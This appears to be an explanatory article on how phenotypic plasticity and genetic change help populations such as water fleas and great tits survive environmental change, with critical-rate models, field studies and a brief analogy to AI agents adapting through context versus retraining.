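# Phenotypic plasticity versus heritable change in surviving rapid environmental change

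## Changes within a lifetime and changes that are passed on

A population that cannot move away from a rapidly changing environment can survive in two ways. Its members can adjust within their own lifetimes through *phenotypic plasticity*, the capacity of a single genotype (an individual's set of genes) to produce different traits or behaviour in different environments. The population can also undergo *heritable change*, a change over generations in what descendants receive, which in organisms means genes. The two often happen together, and plasticity can either help or hinder heritable change. A similar distinction applies to AI agents, since some of what an agent learns disappears when its task ends and some of it reaches later versions.

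Water fleas, tiny freshwater crustaceans of the genus *Daphnia*, can show both kinds of change. In some species, a young water flea that smells predators grows a helmet, an extension of the exoskeleton on its head that makes it harder to catch. Harris, Bartlett and Lloyd (2012) report in *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* that the chemicals predators release can double a helmet's relative size. The animal's genes don't change, and if the smell goes away, the helmet ends up smaller. In a lake where predators have hunted for many decades, water fleas with genes for long helmets could leave more offspring, and those genes could become common. Their descendants would then grow long helmets even in water that doesn't smell of predators.

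Breeding animals from the two lakes can show whether their differences are plastic or heritable, which netting them alone cannot. Water fleas mostly reproduce by cloning, so researchers can raise genetically identical animals in different conditions, where any difference between them must come from the environment, as Ebert (2022) explains in *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution*. Researchers can also raise different genotypes in the same conditions. Kerfoot and Weider (2004), in *Experimental paleoecology (resurrection ecology)*, used this second method to compare animals from different periods. They hatched dormant eggs from dated layers of mud in Portage Lake, Michigan, where the balance between fish and invertebrate predators had shifted over the past century, and reared the hatchlings in the same conditions. Helmet and spine lengths had changed over time, so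 the change was genetic. It is a little less certain that predators caused it, because one genetic marker had also shifted, and Kerfoot and Weider could not tell whether selection or the chance make-up of the founding animals was responsible.

### Reaction norms and the moving optimum

A *reaction norm* describes how the trait a genotype produces varies with the environment. Richard Woltereck coined the term in 1909 while working on water fleas, according to *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures*. He plotted the head height of several strains against their food supply, got a different curve for each, and concluded that animals inherit the curve itself.

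The simplest reaction norm is a straight line:

z = a + b·E

Here z is the trait, such as helmet length, and E is the environment, such as predator density. The intercept a, which is heritable, is the trait value the genotype produces when E is zero. The slope b measures plasticity, so a genotype with b = 0 grows the same helmet at any predator density.

The environment also determines which helmet is best. The *optimum* is the trait value that gives the highest survival and reproduction in current conditions. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, assume that the optimum also changes linearly with the environment, with slope B. If E = 0 stands for the old conditions and the trait is measured from its old optimum, the current optimum is B·E. A population that had adapted to the old conditions then starts with a = 0. *Mismatch*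 is the distance between the population's average trait and the optimum.

Let B = 2, so that the optimal helmet length increases by two units for each extra unit of predators, E. A population with b = 2 grows exactly those two units, so its mismatch stays at zero however much E changes, with no genetic change needed. With b = 1, helmets lengthen by only one unit, and the gap widens by one for every unit of E. With b = 3, they lengthen by one unit too many, which uses material on armour the animal does not need. In the last two cases, only a heritable change in a or b can close the gap.

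All this assumes that the animal detects E correctly, but it actually responds to a *cue*, a signal that may or may not predict the conditions that decide its success. A water flea, for example, responds to the scent of predators rather than to their number. If something in the water broke down half of the scent, a genotype with b = 2 would grow the helmet that suits half the danger, just as a genotype with b = 1 would in clean water. A cue that varies at random is worse, because the animal then keeps changing in response to noise. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, report the theoretical prediction that strong plasticity raises the risk of extinction when cues are unreliable.

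### What mismatch does to population growth

Mismatch matters because it costs lives or offspring. The standard model gives each individual a chance of survival that falls away from the optimum along a bell curve. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* writes it as w = w_max·exp(−(θ − z)²/2ω²), where θ is the optimum, w_max is survival at the optimum and ω² sets how wide the curve is. Averaging over a population whose trait has variance σ² gives another bell curve, slightly wider. Its logarithm yields the growth rate per generation:

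r = r_max − γx²/2

In this equation, r is the growth rate, positive when the population grows and negative when it shrinks. The term r_max is the growth rate when the average trait is at the optimum, x is the mismatch, and γ is the strength of selection around the optimum, equal to 1/(ω² + σ²). Because x is squared, the growth rate falls slowly at first and then faster as the mismatch increases.

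Chevin and colleagues illustrate their model with r_max = 0.14, γ = 1/51 and B = 2, and measure the trait in units of its standard deviation. With those values, an environment that has moved four units from the old conditions has the following effects before any heritable change.

| Slope b | Average trait | Mismatch x | Growth rate r | Change in a that restores the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 (too short) | −0.49 | +8 |
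| 1 | 4 | 4 (too short) | −0.02 | +4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.14 | none |
| 3 | 12 | 4 (too long) | −0.02 | −4 |

The population with no plasticity loses almost 40% of its members each generation, while the one with half the ideal slope loses less than 2%. Population size stays constant at a mismatch of about 3.8, where γx²/2 equals r_max.

A shrinking population can still recover, because a poor fit with the environment also drives selection. Animals nearer the optimum leave more offspring, and part of their advantage is heritable. *Evolutionary rescue* is heritable change that saves a population that would otherwise have died out. *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* describes a U-shaped curve in population size, which falls while the population fits its environment badly and rises as better genes spread.

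The starting points above lead to very different outcomes. If half the variance in the trait is heritable, as Chevin and colleagues assume, and the environment changes once and then stays constant, the population with b = 1 needs about six generations of selection before it stops shrinking, and loses roughly a twentieth of its numbers on the way. The population with b = 0 needs about 77 generations. By then it would have fallen to less than a millionth of its original size, so in practice it would go extinct before it could adapt genetically. In this sense, plasticity gives a population time to evolve. The calculation is idealised, since it holds genetic variation constant and ignores chance, which matters more as numbers fall.

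*Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains why evolutionary rescue is hard to demonstrate in the wild. Extinction depends partly on chance, so a convincing test needs many replicate populations and many generations. Outside a laboratory, a population may also rebound simply because conditions improved.

### Plasticity is inherited too

The slope b can evolve, as a can, because it also depends on genes. Where genotypes differ in slope, selection can change it.

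Carter, Lind and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of a predator-induced, nonlinear reaction norm*, measured genetic differences in plasticity in *Daphnia pulex*, a species that grows small spikes on its neck, called neckteeth, when it smells midge larvae. They took 12 clones from two ponds in Sheffield, about eight kilometres apart. One pond held only invertebrate predators, mainly midge larvae, while the other also held fish. The animals they tested came from mothers whose line had spent three generations in the laboratory, which removed any lingering influence of the pond. They exposed each clone to seven concentrations of midge scent. On a scale from 0 to 100, clones from the midge pond reached an average maximum response of 74, against 55 for clones from the pond with fish, and they needed about a third as much scent to reach half their maximum response. Five clones are a small sample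 of a pond, and the estimates for the fish pond are imprecise. Still, animals in identical jars responded differently because of their genes, and selection can act on such differences.

The straight line is only an approximation, since the curves in the same experiment were S-shaped, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Sensitivity to the scent and the size of the maximum response also tended to be genetically correlated, so selection on either would change the other. If selection raises a and brings b closer to zero, a trait that once needed a cue can evolve to develop without it, a process known as genetic assimilation.

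The *cost of plasticity* may explain why evolution has not given every organism a slope that matches B. This cost is the fitness an organism loses by maintaining or using the capacity to adjust. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* specifies that the cost applies even when the trait matches the optimum, so it includes the upkeep of the machinery for smelling predators but not the fitness lost through a mismatch, such as growing the wrong helmet. Chevin and colleagues distinguish costs of being able to change from costs that rise with the amount an organism changes. In their model, a cost lowers r_max and therefore the critical rate, the fastest steady environmental change a population can survive indefinitely. If the cost is high enough, an intermediate slope does better than one that matches B.

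There is little evidence, however, that plasticity has large costs. According to *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability*, researchers have seldom found costs, and those they found were mild. Yet plasticity is far from universal. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* cites a synthesis of plant transplant studies in which about half the traits showed no significant plasticity. Limits on plasticity probably explain much of this. A population may lack the genetic variation to evolve a better plastic response, and an organism may be unable to produce the right trait through plasticity or may have no reliable cue to follow.

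Plasticity also works on different timescales. Reversible plasticity lets an individual change back and forth, as a lizard does when it moves between sun and shade. Developmental plasticity sets a trait during growth, often in a short sensitive period. The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, for example, grows few or no neckteeth if it isn't exposed to predator scent as an embryo, even if it is exposed later. In parental-effect plasticity, the parent's environment shapes the offspring. For example, water fleas whose mothers smelled predators start life with larger helmets.

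Parental effects are hard to classify as either adjustments within a lifetime or changes that are passed on. Here they count as plasticity, since the genes do not change. Harris and colleagues urge caution about the helmets because embryos develop inside the mother's brood pouch and may have sensed the scent directly. Only an effect that lasted into the great-grandchildren would settle whether the response was passed on, and even the grandmothers' exposure had little influence on helmets.

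### The same distinction in AI agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its *weights* are numerical parameters, often many billions of them, that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. The *context* is the text and data the model takes as input, including the conversation so far, any files it has opened and the results of its own actions. The *prompt* is the part of the context that a user or developer supplies, typically instructions. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. An agent may also save a *stored artifact*, which is a note, tool or written strategy that later instances read.

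An agent that fixes bugs for a company may find that the company has replaced the software that runs its tests. The agent tries the old command, gets an error, finds the new manual and continues correctly. It has adapted through its context alone. That context is lost when the session closes, so the next instance tries the old command and gets the same error. The lesson survives only if it ends up somewhere more durable. The agent can write a note for its successors, or an engineer can add a line to the saved prompt or rewrite the scaffold to call the new software. The developer can also retrain the model on records of such sessions, which puts the lesson into the weights.

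An agent's adjustment within a context thus resembles plasticity, and a change to its weights, saved prompts, stored artifacts or scaffolds resembles heritable change. The agent's behaviour corresponds to z, and the error message is a cue. The inheritance of plasticity also has a counterpart, because training shapes how well a model uses the information in its context.

This analogy could fail in some obvious ways. An agent can more or less leave its successors a written record of what it has learned, which a water flea cannot do with what it learns about midges. An engineer edits a prompt to solve a known problem, whereas mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. The growth equation applies only where an agent's success determines how many copies of it exist. Elsewhere, the closest equivalent to fitness is how well the agent does its tasks.

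The reasoning about slopes is the part most likely to apply to AI agents too. If it does, an agent that can adjust fully to a change using its context should gain little from new weights or notes, while one that adjusts only halfway should gain a lot. An agent that responds strongly to misleading text should also do worse than one that ignores it. Experiments can test all of these predictions, and any of them could turn out false.

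## Great tits and a steadily warming spring

The great tit, *Parus major*, is a small songbird that feeds its chicks on caterpillars, which are abundant only briefly. Biologists have studied the great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since 1947, ringing the birds to identify individuals and recording when each female lays her first egg. Springs there have become steadily warmer, so the records let biologists estimate how much plasticity helps a wild population when the best time to lay keeps shifting.

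The chicks eat mainly caterpillars, especially winter moth caterpillars, which feed on young oak leaves and then drop to the ground to pupate. A brood needs the most food when it is about ten days old, so a female has to start laying weeks before the caterpillars peak. Simmonds, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *Phenological asynchrony*, put the best hatching date at about 13 days before the peak. If a female lays too late, her chicks are hungriest when most of the caterpillars have gone. Caterpillars peak earlier in warm weather, so the birds have to lay earlier too. In reaction-norm terms, laying date is the trait z, spring temperature is the environment E, and the optimum is the laying date that matches the chicks' greatest need to the greatest supply of caterpillars.

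### Separating plasticity from genetic change

Average laying dates at Wytham moved about two weeks earlier in half a century. Individual females could have been adjusting to warmer springs, or genes for early laying could have been spreading. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, separated these explanations by comparing each female's laying dates across years. A bird keeps the same genes all her life, so if she lays earlier in warm springs than in cool ones, the difference is due to plasticity.

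The study used 4,742 breeding attempts between 1960 and 2010 by 1,874 females that bred at least twice. For each attempt, it took the average temperature from 15 February to 25 April and subtracted the average over all the springs in which that female bred. Plotting laying date against this difference gives the slope of a typical female's reaction norm. She laid 4.98 days earlier for each extra degree Celsius.

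The slope between females was 4.31 days per degree, slightly shallower than the slope within them. Genetic change would have made it steeper, because females that lived in later, warmer decades would have laid even earlier than their plasticity accounts for. Each slope has a standard error of about half a day, so a small genetic shift could go undetected, but plasticity explains most of the change in laying date.

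Vedder and colleagues used the timing of caterpillars to measure the slope of the optimum, which is how far the best laying date shifts per degree. Researchers had trapped caterpillars as they dropped from the oaks and, in 43 of the years, recorded the date by which half the season's total had fallen. This date came 5.30 days earlier per degree of warming. If the time between laying and the brood's greatest need for food is fixed, the best laying date moves by the same amount. Estimating the optimum from the most successful birds would have been riskier, because birds in good condition may both lay early and raise more young, making early laying look better than it is.

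The two slopes are therefore b = −4.98 and B = −5.30, both negative because warmth makes the dates earlier. For each degree of warming, the birds fall behind the caterpillars by 0.32 days, or about eight hours.

Recent data suggest that the birds are still keeping up with the caterpillars. In *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 12,000 breeding attempts from 1965 to 2023, a period in which the breeding season warmed by 1.88°C. Laying moved 16.5 days earlier and the caterpillars about 16 days, and the mismatch between them did not change. The slope of 4.98 days per degree would predict a shift in laying of only about nine days. The two studies averaged temperature over different parts of the year, which may explain the difference. López-Idiáquez and colleagues also leave open the possibility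 that the birds take cues from the trees as well as from temperature.

### Deriving the critical rate

A mismatch of eight hours per degree is very small, but it would add up if spring kept warming and nothing else changed. In Chevin and colleagues' model, genetic change eventually stops the mismatch from growing. The critical rate is the fastest warming at which this happens before the population starts to shrink.

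Suppose that the temperature rises by η degrees a year and that a generation lasts T years. In one generation, the optimum moves by BηT and plasticity moves the average laying date by bηT. The mismatch x therefore grows by

|B − b|·ηT

Selection reduces the mismatch by changing the intercept a. The size of this change depends on the population's genetic variance, h²σ², where h² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that comes from the genes parents pass on. With γ again standing for the strength of selection around the optimum, the model, as Greenspoon and Spencer (2021) set it out in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, has evolution closing this much of the mismatch per generation:

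γh²σ²·x

At first x is small, so genetic change is slow and the population falls further behind. As x grows, genetic change speeds up, until it closes as much of the gap in each generation as warming opens. From then on the population trails the optimum at a constant distance. Setting the two amounts equal gives this lag:

x = |B − b|·ηT / (γh²σ²)

The population survives only if it can still grow at that distance from the optimum. The growth equation used earlier was per generation. For growth per year, with r_max also per year, it becomes

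r = r_max − γx²/(2T)

Growth reaches zero when x = √(2·r_max·T/γ), the largest mismatch the population can tolerate indefinitely. The critical rate, η_c, is the rate of warming that makes the constant lag equal to this limit:

η_c = (h²σ²/|B − b|)·√(2·r_max·γ/T)

Since the gap between the slopes is in the denominator, halving it doubles the critical rate, and a perfect match removes the limit. Doubling the genetic variance also doubles the critical rate. Stronger selection raises it too, even though selection works by killing birds or leaving them with fewer offspring. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that under weak selection a population has to fall further from the optimum, to a lower growth rate, before it evolves fast enough to keep pace. This holds only up to a point. Extremely strong selection harms even a population whose average is at the optimum, because so many of its members differ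 from the average.

They also point out that a steady trend is harder to survive than a single shift, because a population that shrinks after a single shift can still recover. If the optimum keeps moving and the population is shrinking at its constant lag, it never catches up. As it shrinks, it also loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further.

### What the formula gives for Wytham

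Vedder and colleagues estimated a genetic variance of 2.62 (in square days), a selection strength of 0.0061, a generation time of 1.81 years and a maximum growth rate of 0.49 a year. With these values, selection closes only 1.6% of the mismatch in each generation. The population can tolerate a mismatch of about 17 days, at which point genetic change would shift laying dates by about 0.15 days a year. Laying has to shift by 5.30 days per degree of warming, and plasticity covers all but 0.32 of those days, so the population can keep up with warming of 0.47°C a year. Without plasticity, genetic change would have to account for all 5.30 days, and the fastest warming the population could keep up with would fall to 0.028°C a year.

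Wytham was projected to warm by 0.030°C a year under high greenhouse gas emissions, 0.025°C under medium emissions and 0.021°C under low emissions. With its plasticity, the population could withstand warming more than 15 times as fast as the high-emissions projection. Without plasticity, it would barely keep up under medium emissions and narrowly fail to keep up under high emissions.

These estimates are close enough to the threshold that their uncertainty matters. Vedder and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of values from within that uncertainty and counted how often the critical rate fell below 0.030. They report the results as probabilities of extinction, 0.001 with plasticity and 0.60 without it. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about the birds' traits but don't account for chance events such as a run of bad winters.

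The 60% is also not the chance of extinction by 2100, because the model lets warming continue indefinitely. In a population without plasticity, warming of 0.030°C a year would eventually produce a mismatch of 18 days, just over the limit of 17. A population that started perfectly matched would take more than three centuries to reach that limit, by which time the springs would be about 10°C warmer. The comparison shows how much the population depends on plasticity, but it is a poor guide to when the birds would disappear.

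The estimate of 0.47°C a year is also much less certain than the conclusion that the birds are safe. The gap of 0.32 days per degree is smaller than the standard error of either slope, so the true gap could easily be zero or a full day per degree. A gap of one day per degree would cut the critical rate to 0.15°C a year, still five times the projected warming. The critical rate would fall below the projected 0.030°C a year only if the gap were about five days per degree, which would mean almost no plasticity.

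Birds that breed more slowly can withstand only much slower environmental change. Across 13 bird species, Vedder and colleagues found that the maximum growth rate, r_max, falls almost in proportion as generations get longer. A long generation lowers the critical rate in two ways, because the population grows more slowly and the optimum moves further between generations. The table applies the formula to the Wytham great tits and to a bird with a ten-year generation, for which their relationship gives an r_max of about 0.11, using the same genetic variance and selection strength for both.

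| Gap between the slopes, in days per °C | Critical rate for great tits, °C a year | Critical rate with a ten-year generation, °C a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32, as at Wytham | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 2.65, half the ideal slope | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| 5.30, no plasticity | 0.028 | 0.006 |

Great tits with half the ideal slope would survive the projected warming, but the longer-lived bird would need a slope within about a day per degree of the ideal. Such a close match may be unusual. Vedder and colleagues cite a large survey of British species in which animals that eat other animals had shifted their seasonal timing only about half as fast as plants and plant-eaters. If long-lived predators have only half the plasticity they need, they are in more danger than the Wytham results suggest. Such species may have evolved better plasticity because they cannot rely on rapid genetic change,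 but the data are not enough to tell.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both reaction norms in the formula are straight lines, however warm it gets. At 0.47°C a year, spring would be 47°C warmer after a century, so the figure cannot be a forecast. It describes how the population would respond if the relationships seen between 1960 and 2010 held at every temperature. Chevin and colleagues warn that a plastic response may level off at a physiological limit, or that extreme conditions may disrupt it. Oaks, caterpillars and birds could each reach such a limit at a different temperature. Experiments with mountain plants moved outside their usual range test this kind of extrapolation more directly.

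The formula also works only if temperature remains a good cue. Vedder and colleagues found no significant change over the years in how caterpillar timing responded to temperature. The future is less certain, partly because the birds have to commit to a breeding time early. Simmonds and colleagues found that hatching dates were best predicted by temperatures up to 10 May, while caterpillar dates depended on temperatures up to 20 May. A late warm spell can therefore bring the caterpillars forward after the eggs are laid.

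Females can make up for some of this. According to *Incubation behavior adjustments, driven by ambient temperature variation, improve synchrony* (2017), they adjust their incubation to the temperature right up to hatching, which brings their chicks closer to the caterpillar peak. Laying date alone therefore understates their plasticity. However, López-Idiáquez and colleagues note that great tits have more scope to change hatching dates in cool weather than in warm.

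The genetic estimate is deliberately cautious, because it comes from an analysis with a heritability of only 0.03, well below many published figures for laying date. Vedder and colleagues suspect that those figures are too high because related birds often breed in similar places, which can make the effects of shared surroundings look genetic. If the true genetic variance were higher, the critical rate would rise in proportion. Other simplifications work in the opposite direction by ignoring factors that would slow evolution. Females mostly determine the laying date, so selection acts on only half the parents, and adults may survive a badly timed season and breed again with the same genes. Overall, Vedder and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the birds' capacity for genetic change.

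Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, are more sceptical. They simulated about 120,000 populations without plasticity under steady environmental change, drawing parameters such as heritability from surveys of wild species. They concluded that most species can sustain genetic change of no more than 2–4% of a trait's standard deviation per generation. They find it remarkable that the Wytham model allows nearly half a degree of warming a year, far more than the current global rate, and object that it assumes plasticity is linear, carries no fitness penalty and is the same in every individual.

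Pagel and colleagues are right to object to the assumptions, but their limit on genetic change does not overturn the result for Wytham. At the critical rate of warming, the birds would have to change genetically by about 5% of a standard deviation per generation, slightly more than Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable. Capping genetic change at 2–4% would lower the critical rate to between 0.19 and 0.37°C a year, still at least six times the projected warming. Without plasticity, the same cap would give a critical rate of only 0.01 to 0.02°C a year, and most of that range is below the warming expected even under low emissions. If the cap is right, the Wytham birds depend on plasticity even more than Vedder and colleagues supposed.

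Pagel and colleagues also suggest that the Wytham birds may already be under strain, because their laying dates have been shifting by 4–6% of a standard deviation per generation and now vary much less than they did in the 1960s. This would be worrying if the shift were genetic, but comparing the same females across years suggests that it is mostly plastic.

### A projection that ends in collapse

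Simmonds and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same wood. They built a simulation that follows the population year by year to 2100. It tracks hatching date rather than laying date and divides it into a genetic part and a plastic part. Survival and breeding depend on timing, winter and spring weather, competition between birds, and the crop of beech nuts, an important winter food. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of three emissions scenarios, with different weather in each run.

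For most of the century the simulated population did well. Plasticity kept hatching closely timed to the caterpillar season, and milder winters and wetter springs helped more birds survive. Under high emissions, however, the caterpillar season then began to shift earlier faster than hatching did. By 2100 the population had died out in 17% of those runs, compared with 3.8% under medium emissions and 0.5% under low emissions. Most extinctions came after 2075, often in populations that had seemed stable. Every population whose average hatching date was more than 24 days late in any single year went extinct.

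Genetic change contributed little to earlier hatching. Across all scenarios, plasticity advanced hatching by a median of 0.12 days a year and evolution by 0.005, or less than half a day over the whole period. In most of the high-emissions runs, evolution sped up around 2072, when the mismatch had become harmful, but it was still too slow to close the gap. The plastic part of hatching date also began to vary less around then, which Simmonds and colleagues interpret as plasticity reaching its limits. The exact year may be partly an artefact, since they generated the weather in three blocks and the last one starts in 2071.

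The two models give different results largely because they use different slopes. Simmonds and colleagues estimated that great tits advance by 4.35 days per degree and caterpillars by 6.38, a gap of about two days, compared with a third of a day for Vedder and colleagues. Simmonds and colleagues used average daily maximum temperatures and a different period of spring for each species, so their slopes are not strictly comparable with each other or with those of Vedder and colleagues. But they expected both periods to warm at almost the same rate, in which case a gap this large would leave the birds further and further behind the caterpillars they feed on.

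The slopes are only part of the explanation. With the wider gap of two days, the critical-rate formula gives 0.074°C a year, still more than twice the projected warming. The simulated birds were also less tolerant of bad timing. When Simmonds and colleagues kept them seven days late every year, the population died out within 50 years, whereas the values of Vedder and colleagues allow a lag of 17 days. Using both the two-day gap and the seven-day limit in the earlier equations lowers the critical rate to about 0.030°C a year, almost exactly the warming projected under high emissions. This rough comparison suggests that modest changes to two estimates can shift the prediction for a population from very safe to the edge of survival.

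Variation from year to year also matters. In the critical-rate model, every spring is slightly warmer than the last, while the simulation includes unusually warm springs that can leave an already late population much further behind. Damage rises with the square of the mismatch, so a bad year harms the population more than a good year helps it. Vedder and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out this variation could make their model understate the importance of plasticity, because a population cannot adapt genetically to changes that come and go within a generation.

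The pace of warming also differs, because it increases in the later decades of the high-emissions scenario. Greenspoon and Spencer studied this in general terms by modifying the model of Chevin and colleagues so that environmental change sped up or slowed down but reached the same total. Both patterns caused more extinctions than steady change, because each includes a period in which the environment changes faster than average. A population may therefore survive decades of slow warming but be unable to cope with the faster warming that follows.

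Greenspoon and Spencer also modeled offspring that respond to the conditions their parents experienced. When the environment changed smoothly, these parental effects protected a population about as well as plasticity within a single lifetime, because conditions hardly differed from one generation to the next. They worked less well when random fluctuations made the parents' conditions a poor guide to their offspring's.

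The records up to 2023 cannot show which model is right about Wytham, because both predict that the birds will keep up at this stage. The real birds might do better than the simulated ones, because they could switch to other prey or more immigrants could arrive, and the simulation allowed for neither. It also tended to underestimate bird numbers in earlier tests. The simulation is most useful as a warning that a stable population is weak evidence of safety when the damage from mismatch stays small at first and then rises steeply.

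### Dutch great tits that fell behind

In the Hoge Veluwe, a national park in the Netherlands, caterpillars now tend to peak well before great tit chicks need them most. The caterpillars' timing shifts by 4.01 days per degree, less than at Wytham, but the birds also respond less strongly than those at Wytham. Thomas Reed, who studied the birds, told Susan Milius of *Science News* that the caterpillars are more sensitive to temperature than the birds and take their cues at a different time in spring. Other researchers estimated a critical rate for the Dutch birds and found a worse outlook than at Wytham. Vedder and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lower plasticity, weaker selection and faster projected warming.

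Yet the mismatch has had little effect on the size of the Dutch population. Reed, Jenouvrier and Visser (2013), in *Phenological mismatch strongly affects individual fitness but not population demography*, analysed 37 years of records. They found that pairs that breed earlier leave more surviving offspring, which selects for earlier laying, but that years with a poor match are not followed by a clear drop in numbers. One likely reason is that when fewer chicks leave the nest, each has fewer rivals for food and space and a better chance of surviving to breed.

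This is a serious problem for the critical-rate model, which assumes that the same mismatch drives both selection and population growth. In the Hoge Veluwe, selection can be strong while growth hardly changes, so the formula may predict a decline that competition prevents. The link between mismatch and growth seems stronger at Wytham, though still modest. Vedder and colleagues report that how well the birds' timing matches the caterpillars' explains about 13% of the variation in annual population growth there.

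Selection could close the gap in the Netherlands either by making all females lay earlier or by making them more responsive to temperature. Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, used records from 1973 to 2016 to test for both. They found that selection favoured females that lay early at any given temperature (the elevation of the reaction norm, or intercept a), but not those that respond more strongly to warmth (its slope b). Plasticity evolves quickly in models of sudden environmental shifts, but there is no sign that selection is improving it in the Dutch birds.

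The Dutch birds may remain stable, or competition may be hiding the effects of a growing mismatch until it becomes too large to offset, as happens in the simulations of Wytham. Evidence from other species offers little help in deciding between these possibilities. Samplonius and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the evidence base for temperature mediated phenological asynchrony*, set out five criteria for showing that such mismatches pose a growing risk to animals. They found only two taxa for which researchers had assessed all five, in 109 papers covering 129 taxa.

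## Simulated populations after a sudden shift

For the great tits of Wytham, each spring is on average only slightly warmer than the last. If conditions instead change abruptly and stay changed, as they might when a new predator arrives, a population faces the whole mismatch in the first generation and has to recover before it dies out. Researchers have studied this case mainly with equations and simulations, because they can put thousands of identical populations through the same shift and change one assumption at a time.

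### A worked illustration

In this hypothetical example, a population of 10,000 animals starts with its trait at the optimum, which then jumps to a new value and stays there. The growth equation used earlier, r = r_max − γx²/2, applies with r_max = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, so the population shrinks when the mismatch x exceeds about 7.1. Plasticity immediately moves every animal's trait towards the new optimum by up to 6 units. Evolution then closes 5% of the remaining mismatch in each generation.

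| Size of the shift | Mismatch after plasticity | Growth rate at first | Lowest number with plasticity | Lowest number without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.34 | 10,000 (no decline) | about 1,700 |
| 14 | 8 | −0.14 | about 7,900 | about 2 |
| 20 | 14 | −1.46 | about 2 | far below 1 |

After a shift of 10, plasticity alone keeps the population growing. Plasticity makes the change much easier to survive, but a population without it would probably have recovered too, after falling to about 1,700.

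After a shift of 14, the population needs both plasticity and evolution. With plasticity but no evolution, the mismatch would stay at 8 and the population would shrink by 13% every generation until it disappeared after about 65 generations. With evolution but no plasticity, the mismatch would take 14 generations to fall below 7.1, and only about two animals would be left by then. With both, the population shrinks for only three generations and has passed 10,000 again after seven.

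Plasticity effectively subtracts six units from the shift. After a shift of 20, it leaves a mismatch of 14, so the population is no better off than one without plasticity after a shift of 14. This reduction makes the difference between survival and extinction only for shifts within a certain range.

In the equation, a population can recover from two animals, but a real population that small would probably die out by chance or have too little useful genetic variation. In *Phenotypic plasticity in evolutionary rescue experiments*, Chevin, Gallet and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in which Bell and Gonzalez exposed yeast to high salt. Larger starting populations were more likely to survive, apparently because they were more likely to already contain a cell with the right mutation. Plasticity that keeps numbers up should therefore also preserve the genetic variation needed for evolution.

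Some direct evidence now supports the idea that plasticity gives populations time to evolve. UNC Graduate School's *Former Royster fellow links plasticity and persistence* (2026) reports an experiment by the biologist Emily Harmon on rotifers, microscopic freshwater animals that complete a generation in a day. Populations that showed more plasticity in new environments were more likely to persist and to evolve. According to Harmon, nobody had shown this link directly before, although the idea goes back to the 1890s.

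In the example, plasticity is a fixed response that carries no fitness penalty and relies on a perfect cue. Relaxing these assumptions can make plasticity more useful than it appears in the table, or make it harmful.

### How plasticity evolves after a shift

In 2009 Russell Lande modeled how a population adapts to a sudden environmental shift when both the slope and the intercept of its reaction norm can evolve. In his model, plasticity first increases quickly, and then genetic changes in the intercept slowly replace much of it.

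The first phase is fast because a large shift exposes genetic differences that had little effect before. If two genotypes have the same intercept but their slopes differ by 0.2, they produce the same trait when the environment E is zero. When E is 4, their traits differ by 0.8. In general, the genetic variance of the trait is

σ_a² + σ_b²·E²

where σ_a² is the genetic variance of the intercept and σ_b² that of the slope. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, illustrate Lande's phases with σ_a² = 0.1, σ_b² = 0.05 and a shift from E = 0 to E = 4. The genetic variance then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and differences in slope account for eight-ninths of it. Individuals nearest the new optimum are mostly those with steep slopes, so selection makes the slope steeper.

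In the long run, the best slope for the reaction norm is ρ times B, where ρ is the correlation between conditions during development and the conditions that later decide survival, and B is the slope of the optimum. An organism whose cue has a correlation of 0.5 should therefore make half the adjustment that a perfect cue would justify. In the illustration, the correlation is 0.5 before the shift and 0.4 after it. With B set to 1, so that the new optimum is 4, the average reaction norm changes as follows.

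| Stage | Slope b | Intercept a | Average trait at E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the shift | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| End of the first phase | 0.94 | 0.22 | 4 |
| End of the second phase | 0.40 | 2.40 | 4 |

By the end of the first phase, the average trait matches the optimum, but the slope is more than twice as steep as the cue justifies. The steep slope is harmful only because the environment still fluctuates around its new average and the animals overreact to each fluctuation. Selection therefore favours shallower slopes and higher intercepts, but only weakly, so the second phase takes a long time.

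Chevin and Lande added population size to this theory in 2010, and the review by Chevin and colleagues summarises their findings. A population's existing plasticity reduces the effective size of the shift and slows the initial decline, as in the worked example. The evolution of steeper slopes then speeds up adaptation, and it helps more when differences in slope account for more of the trait's genetic variance. If the shift is large enough for the benefit of a steeper slope to exceed any cost of plasticity, the population recovers mainly through the evolution of plasticity. After a smaller shift, the population can recover with little change in its average slope.

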